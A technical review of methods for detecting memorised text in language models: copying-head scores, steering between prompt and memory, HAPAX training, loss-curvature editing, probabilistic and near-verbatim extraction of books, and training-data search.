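To see which heads favoured which answer, Yu and colleagues used head attribution. If $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ writes at the last position, and $u$ is a city's unembedding vector, the head's preference for the memorised answer is

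$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot o_h.$$

They computed this for 200 prompts. The model had given the memorised answer for half of them and the answer in the prompt for the other half. They then scaled the value vectors of promising heads and kept the heads with the strongest effect. Multiplying the value vectors of head 7 in layer 15 by -0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised answers to 4%.

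A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it. The result therefore shows that manipulating the head is an effective way to change the model's answers, but not that the model normally depends on the head to that extent. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to about 50%. The intervention also failed on CounterFact, a dataset with many other kinds of facts, where both the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt became less common.

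Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights too, but with singular vectors rather than eigenvalues. A singular value decomposition writes the head's value and output matrices as

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

When the head reads the direction $v_k$, it writes the direction $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. Because the two directions can differ, singular vectors can reveal associations that eigenvalues miss. For example, in a head where A raises B by 2 and B raises C by 1, all the eigenvalues are zero, but the singular vectors pair A with B at strength 2 and B with C at strength 1.

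Many of the tokens that the Pythia head promoted most strongly were geographical, so an auditor might guess the head's subject from its weights, but not which capitals the model knows. The method was also unreliable, because another head with a similar effect on the answers had a less clear theme.

The team didn't compute copying scores, and a head of this kind could score high or low. If it only links countries to their capitals, the score could be low because the entries lie off the diagonal. But if any place name raises the logits of place names in general, the set has a positive eigenvalue and the head may look like a copying head.

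A copying head also doesn't necessarily show that the model is copying from the prompt. Yu and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues (2023), who found that heads extract facts from an earlier mention of the subject, such as "Poland". Suppose an MLP layer has already added a representation of "Warsaw" to the residual stream at that position. A later head could then copy this representation to the position where the model answers, even though the word "Warsaw" is not in the prompt and the information comes from the weights.

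### Copying scores in hallucination detectors

ReDeEP, Sun and colleagues' hallucination detector, comes closest to using copying scores to separate the two sources. They studied answers that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote with an accurate document in the prompt. Annotators labelled an answer a hallucination if it contradicted the document or went beyond it.

For every generated token, the team took the 10% of document tokens that a head attended to most and averaged their last-layer vectors. The head's external context score is the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's last-layer vector. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average score was higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones.

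Heads with higher copying scores tended to show a larger difference (correlation 0.41), and their context scores tended to track more closely whether an answer was truthful (correlation 0.46). Squaring these correlations, copying scores account for about 17% of the variation between heads in the first measure and 21% in the second.

These correlations are only loosely connected to the heads' outputs. A head's attention determines which document tokens count toward its context score, but the comparison does not directly use the head's OV output. The heads also share the same last-layer vectors, which may explain why almost all of them differ in the same direction. The copying scores were also only estimates of the eigenvalue test.

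Sun and colleagues found better evidence that the selected heads matter by replacing the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers. This increased the model's loss on truthful answers more than the same change to other heads in the same layers. The selected heads therefore help the model use a document, though the test doesn't show whether they behave differently when a model recites training text.

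The detector combines the context scores of copying heads with a measure of how much selected MLP layers change the predicted probabilities. The hallucination score rises as the heads use the document less and as the MLP layers change the probabilities more. On RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers, the better of two versions reached an AUC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.73 for the best existing method tested. The copying score only selects which heads to monitor, so the detector still has to run the model on each answer.

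Detecting hallucination is also different from detecting recitation. A hallucinated answer may appear nowhere in the training data, and a recited sentence may agree with the document and count as truthful. Heads can also attend to the prompt when the model hallucinates. In 77.5% of the cases the team examined, the model attended to the relevant part of the document but failed to use it.

Tan and colleagues built on this method in InterpDetect, which detects hallucinated answers about company finances. They found no such correlation in Qwen3-0.6B, so they didn't use copying scores to select heads. Instead, they gave their classifiers the context scores of all 448 heads and the MLP measures of all 28 layers, keeping 341 of these 476 measurements after removing redundant ones. The best classifier caught 90% of Qwen's hallucinated answers, and 64% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

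The same classifier worked about as well on answers from GPT-4.1 mini, using measurements taken while Qwen3-0.6B processed them. This is possible because one model can often detect that another's answer doesn't fit a document. The approach wouldn't transfer easily to detecting recitation, because whether GPT-4.1 mini memorised a text depends on its own weights.

Neither team compared copying scores with passages labelled as memorised or not memorised. No published study seems to have done so, though one may exist.

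### Switching sources without changing the weights

The same weights can support both copying and recall. Farahani and colleagues switched three models of one to two billion parameters between answering from the prompt and answering from memory by adding a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour, to the residual stream. The weights didn't change, so a weights-only screen would give the same result in both cases.

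To make the vector, the team wrote two sets of passages that mentioned a wrong answer. In one set, the passage presented it as the answer to the question. In the other, the wrong answer appeared in an unrelated sentence. For example, one passage placed Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, on the continent of Dublin, while another described Dublin's gardening season. The steering vector is the difference between the models' average internal vectors for the two sets:

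$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}.$$

The team then added $\alpha v$ at a chosen layer and position. A negative $\alpha$ makes the model treat the passage as more relevant and copy from it, while a positive one favours recall. Setting $\alpha$ to -3 was enough to induce copying at the subject of the question, at the wrong answer or at the last token, and hardly affected fluency. Restoring recall required an $\alpha$ of +30, worked only at the wrong answer and sharply raised perplexity.

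Copying was easier to induce than recall in this sense, but the intervention didn't necessarily succeed more often. For Gemma 2 2B on one set of questions, the paper reports a peak of 66% for restoring the memorised answer. A caption gives 34% for inducing copying, although the main text seems to describe the same figure as recall before steering. The models were also instructed to copy the shortest exact answer from the passage if it contained one, which may have made copying easier.

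When Farahani and colleagues restored recall, attention to the wrong answer fell and attention to the subject rose. The MLP layers' contribution to the memorised answer increased slightly, but the evidence was statistically weak. The positive vector at the subject and the last token made copying much less common without bringing back the memorised answer, so low copying activity alone does not show that a model is recalling something.

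### Models trained to copy less

If copying heads were necessary for recitation, a model with weaker copying heads would recite less. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained models suitable for testing this. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the prediction error on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. These tokens stay in the model's input, but training no longer rewards the model for predicting them by induction.

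One experiment compared an ordinary model with a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters and trained on text from the Pile. HAPAX training excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A stricter version, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens, reduced accuracy by 89%.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) is a later account of the same work. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely. Prefix matching was therefore an especially poor indicator of copying in this model.

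The HAPAX model could still answer questions from its weights. After five examples of countries and their capitals, it named the capital of another country correctly 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model sometimes copied answers from the examples, so it may have known just as many capitals despite its lower score. When Sahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples, 28 tasks showed a statistically significant difference between the models, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them.

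So weaker copying doesn't prevent a model from recalling facts, but reciting a passage exactly is a different task. Neither the main text of the 2025 preprint nor the 2026 project page reports whether the models recite training text. An extraction test should be feasible, because the project page offers the models' weights for download and researchers use the same text collection, the Pile, to test Pythia.

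If the HAPAX model recited less than the ordinary one, this might be because its training left some of the text's tokens out of the loss, rather than because its induction heads were weaker. Şahin and colleagues point out that other researchers leave tokens out specifically to prevent memorisation. Passages without any repeated pairs of tokens would be a fairer test, since HAPAX would have included all their tokens in the loss.

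### How copying heads could help a detector

A model's copying scores might correlate with the number of sequences it appears to have memorised, because memorised text often repeats itself. Licences, lyrics and templates contain phrases that recur within a single document, and copying heads help a model continue them. A model with stronger copying heads might therefore pass more extraction tests, but in many of those passes it would be guessing the continuation from the prompt rather than reciting training text.

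A more promising signal is the opposite pattern, in which the model predicts a token confidently although its copying heads contribute little. An auditor could compute copying scores once and select a set $H$ of high-scoring heads. While the model runs on a passage, the auditor would record the probability of each correct next token $w$, along with the direct contribution of those heads to its logit:

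$$c(w) = \sum_{h \in H} u_w \cdot o_h.$$

Copying heads should contribute a lot to predicting "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". They should contribute little to "thank you very much" in the Dursley sentence if the MLP layers supply the phrase. A high probability with a low $c(w)$ would then suggest that the prediction came from the weights rather than the context.

However, predictions from the weights can reflect general knowledge of English as well as recitation. Almost any model will confidently predict "of" after "in spite" without copying. A long run of confident predictions would be stronger evidence of recitation than a single one, because general knowledge of English cannot determine every word choice in ordinary prose. Even so, a stock legal phrase could produce a long run in a model that had never seen the document in question.

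The value of $c(w)$ could also be low because the copying takes another route, such as through pairs of heads or through heads that copy whole words. It could be high because a head passes on a memorised word that an MLP layer placed at an earlier position. The selection of heads may also be wrong, because the embedding-based score can misjudge heads in later layers.

The two arguments for the screen also lead to opposite rules. If memorised text is repetitive, strong copying activity should be a sign of recitation, but if recall bypasses copying heads, weak activity should be the sign. Neither rule would work throughout a memorised song, because copying activity should be weak in the first chorus and strong in the second.

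The signal might be more useful after an extraction test has found an exact match. Strong copying activity would suggest that the model took the words from the prompt or its earlier output, while weak activity would leave recitation and ordinary prediction as the main explanations. But comparing the continuation with the preceding text already separates many of these cases, without access to the weights. Measuring copying activity would be worth the extra work only if it resolved cases that comparing the words cannot, such as a passage that shares some phrases with its prompt but not enough to determine the continuation.

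## Which other methods detect memorised text, and what do they need?

Other methods can detect memorised text where the eigenvalue copying score cannot, but they all need more than the weights. An extraction test needs a candidate passage, and searching the training data requires access to it. The method closest to an eigenvalue screen also analyses the spectrum of a matrix, but researchers have to estimate that matrix by running the model on text.

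### Ranking weights by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked parts of a model's weights by how sharply the loss rises when they change. If the weights $\theta$ of a trained model move a short distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $d$ of length 1, the loss changes by roughly

$$L(\theta + \epsilon d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, d^\top H d,$$

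where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The factor $d^\top H d$ is the curvature in that direction.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised example curves sharply, because a small change to the relevant weights stops the model from reproducing the passage. But when the curvature is averaged over many texts, a direction in weight space that serves only a memorised passage looks almost flat. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage among 100,000 texts and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.001. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from the company where the team works, gives the same explanation and adds that flat directions also include other patterns that the model rarely uses.

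The full Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The team therefore used K-FAC, an approximation that handles one weight matrix $W$ at a time. If $a$ is the vector that enters $W$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, K-FAC needs only two averages over a sample of text:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

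As *AI Engram* (2026) explains, this treats the layers as independent of one another and, within each layer, treats $a$ and $g$ as independent. The method then has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and compute $A$ and $G$ for the matrices in its MLP layers. The text needs no labels.
2. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$.
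3. Split $W$ into components $C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. Each component reads the direction $v_j$ and writes the direction $u_i$, and its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first accounts for 72% of the total, so an edit that keeps at least 60% of the curvature discards the other three.

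The copying score also uses eigenvalues, but it takes them from a head's OV table, so they depend only on the weights. The eigenvalues of $A$ and $G$ are never negative and describe how the model uses its weights on a particular sample of text, so a different sample would give a different ranking.

### How far recitation fell

Merullo and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, first checking that the ranking separated memorised text from other text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, directions in the bottom half of the ranking were on average 23% more active on memorised text, while those in the top tenth were 26% more active on other text.

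The edit changed two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. The table compares the result with two other edits. Given a list of passages to forget, BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off. The singular-value edit removes the components of a weight matrix with the smallest singular values.

| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
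|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The model had to continue a 64-token prompt from each training passage with the exact next 48 tokens, and supply the last eight tokens of each quotation. The quotations better test whether an edit works on memorised text in general, because the team used none of them to tune the edits.

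The curvature edit also did some general damage, since perplexity rose by 20%, and exact recitation is very sensitive to small errors. An experiment with an image classifier gives better evidence that the edit targets memorisation. In it, 10% of the training images had random labels, which the classifier could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. General damage would not explain the rise in true labels.

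Some of the text could still be recovered from the language model. When Merullo and colleagues changed where the prompts began or ended, the model recited an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have removed the memorised text completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### The cost in arithmetic and facts

The edit also removed abilities that few people would call recitation:

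| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a source in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220. The baseline model wrote the same steps and added the numbers correctly. Recall of rarer kinds of fact declined most. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

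Low curvature indicates that the model seldom uses a direction. These directions support more than recitation, so a detector that flagged any text relying on them would probably also flag sums and obscure facts.

The singular-value edit is the most relevant result for a weights-only screen, because computing singular values requires no text. It worked about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model but less well on a 1B model, where it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit. However, the team used passages the model was known to have memorised to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove. An auditor without such passages would not know which layers to edit. Neither edit identifies what the model has memorised, so the auditor would still have to test the model on particular texts before and after editing.

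### The probability of the true continuation

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no result of greedy extraction with the probability that the model produces the true continuation. If a passage $z$ has a prefix of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $j$ tokens, this is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The tester can calculate a model's chance of producing an exact continuation without sampling any text. The model processes the whole passage once and assigns a probability to each true next token, and the tester multiplies these probabilities. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 1 13B has a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation, although greedy decoding produces a slightly different one.

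The probability also shows how many attempts extraction would take. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n.$$

With $p_z$ at 0.1%, a thousand attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

A probability of 0.1% is high for a long continuation. To reach it over 50 tokens, a model has to give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%. A model will rarely do this by chance on ordinary prose, because too many different words could come next.

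### Two hundred books in fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applies this test to 200 whole books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team drew half at random. The other half includes popular titles, obscure titles, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

The team took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which yields about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability it assigned to the next 50. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The study ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 days of GPU time, or roughly three hours each.

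| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

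A model's average is a misleading measure of how much it has memorised of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Presence in the training data is also a poor guide to memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are of similar size, and all three had trained on both *1984* and *The Alchemist*. With a threshold of 0.1%, however, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek and 6% for Qwen.

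The result also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so a low score can mean the prompt was too short to make the model reproduce the text. However, some long stretches of other books stayed below the threshold at every prompt length.

The passages in this test are short, but Llama 3.1 70B could also reproduce *Harry Potter* at full length. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the team repeatedly gave the model its own output to continue and inserted a chapter heading whenever it stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* reports that tests in 2025 extracted between 4% and 96% of the same book from four commercial models.

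### Setting the threshold

The book study checked its 0.1% threshold on texts that the models could not have memorised, including four books published after Llama 3.1's training. In the published example, a 2025 novel, every continuation fell more than ten orders of magnitude below the threshold, except for copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, exceeded the threshold only on widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned from other sources. A match therefore shows that a model memorised the words, but not which copy it learned them from.

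Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a formal test. The tester scores control passages that resemble the candidates but were not in the training data. With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, a candidate counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. The 1% rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 passages that the model has never seen should expect around 100 false positives. The rate also depends on the controls being as predictable as the candidates.

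The same comparison shows that artificial prompts can produce false positives. Some researchers look for a short string that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treat finding one as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found a string that made Llama 2 13B output a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark of similar length that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

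For a single book, the controls come from a comparable book outside the training data. With Llama 3.1 70B, this gave probability thresholds between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$ for 50-token continuations. A passage with a probability just above $10^{-21}$ would take around $10^{21}$ attempts to produce once, yet that probability is still too high for ordinary prediction to explain. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if its probability exceeds the threshold and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

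### Counting near-exact copies

A test for exact matches can miss a memorised passage because of one extra space. Llama 2 70B had a 78% chance of writing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with an extra space after a dash, but no chance of writing it exactly. The sampling method allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and the original passage contained a token outside that set.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* estimates the total probability of all continuations within a few edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many of these to check individually, and a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper's method instead keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that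 end close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The result is a lower bound because the method can miss some continuations.

The greedy exact test identified 0.61% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data as extractable. Using probabilities raised this to 1.42%, and allowing up to five edits raised it to 2.57%. The rates stayed close to zero for articles written after the model's training, so the looser test's higher rate was not simply due to more false positives.

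### Searching the training data

Unlike an extraction test, a search of the training data starts with the model's output and looks for the same words in the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The data for the 32-billion-parameter version contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

A direct scan of so much text would be far too slow. The tool instead uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so the tool can find them in a few dozen comparisons. It processes a response as follows:

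1. From each position in the response, find the longest run of words that appears exactly in the training data. A run may not continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Keep the runs least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their individual tokens are. A response of 458 tokens keeps at most 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts from the same document.
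5. Rank the documents by how closely their subject matches the prompt and response.

The search took an average of 4.46 seconds per response on a machine with no GPUs and 40 terabytes of fast storage for the index. It doesn't use the model's weights.

A match proves that the words are in the training data, but not that the model memorised them or learned them from the document shown. In one example, the tool matched the phrase "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" to documents in the data, but a model could assemble that sentence from general knowledge. The words might also have been in the prompt. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. A long, unusual match is a good candidate for an extraction test, which can measure how readily the model produces the passage.

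The search can also provide evidence against recitation, which an extraction test cannot. If a complete index contains no copy of a sentence, the model did not recite that exact sentence from its training data. The auditor would have to search for the sentence directly, because the tool's display omits most matches. An exact search also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of seven tokens, but on extracts longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match.

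### Access, cost and output

The table compares these methods with attention-pattern detectors, which raise mostly false alarms when recitation is rare, and with eigenvalue screens, which cannot link a head to a memorised passage.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy extraction | Candidate text and the model's output | One continuation per passage | A text |
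| Probabilistic extraction | Candidate text and token probabilities | One run per passage; about three GPU hours per book and model in the 200-book study | A text, or a model if averaged over many texts |
| Near-exact extraction | Candidate text and token probabilities | About 20 continuations per passage | A text |
| Training-data search | The model's output and its full training data | About 4.5 seconds per response, plus a very large index | A text found in the data, whether or not the model memorised it |
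| Loss curvature | Weights, sample text and some passages known to be memorised | Forward and backward runs over about 20 million tokens | Directions in MLP weights, but no head or text |
| Attention-pattern detector | Weights and labelled passages | Training a classifier, then at least one run per passage | A text |
| Eigenvalue screen | Weights only | A few seconds for GPT-2 Small | A head |
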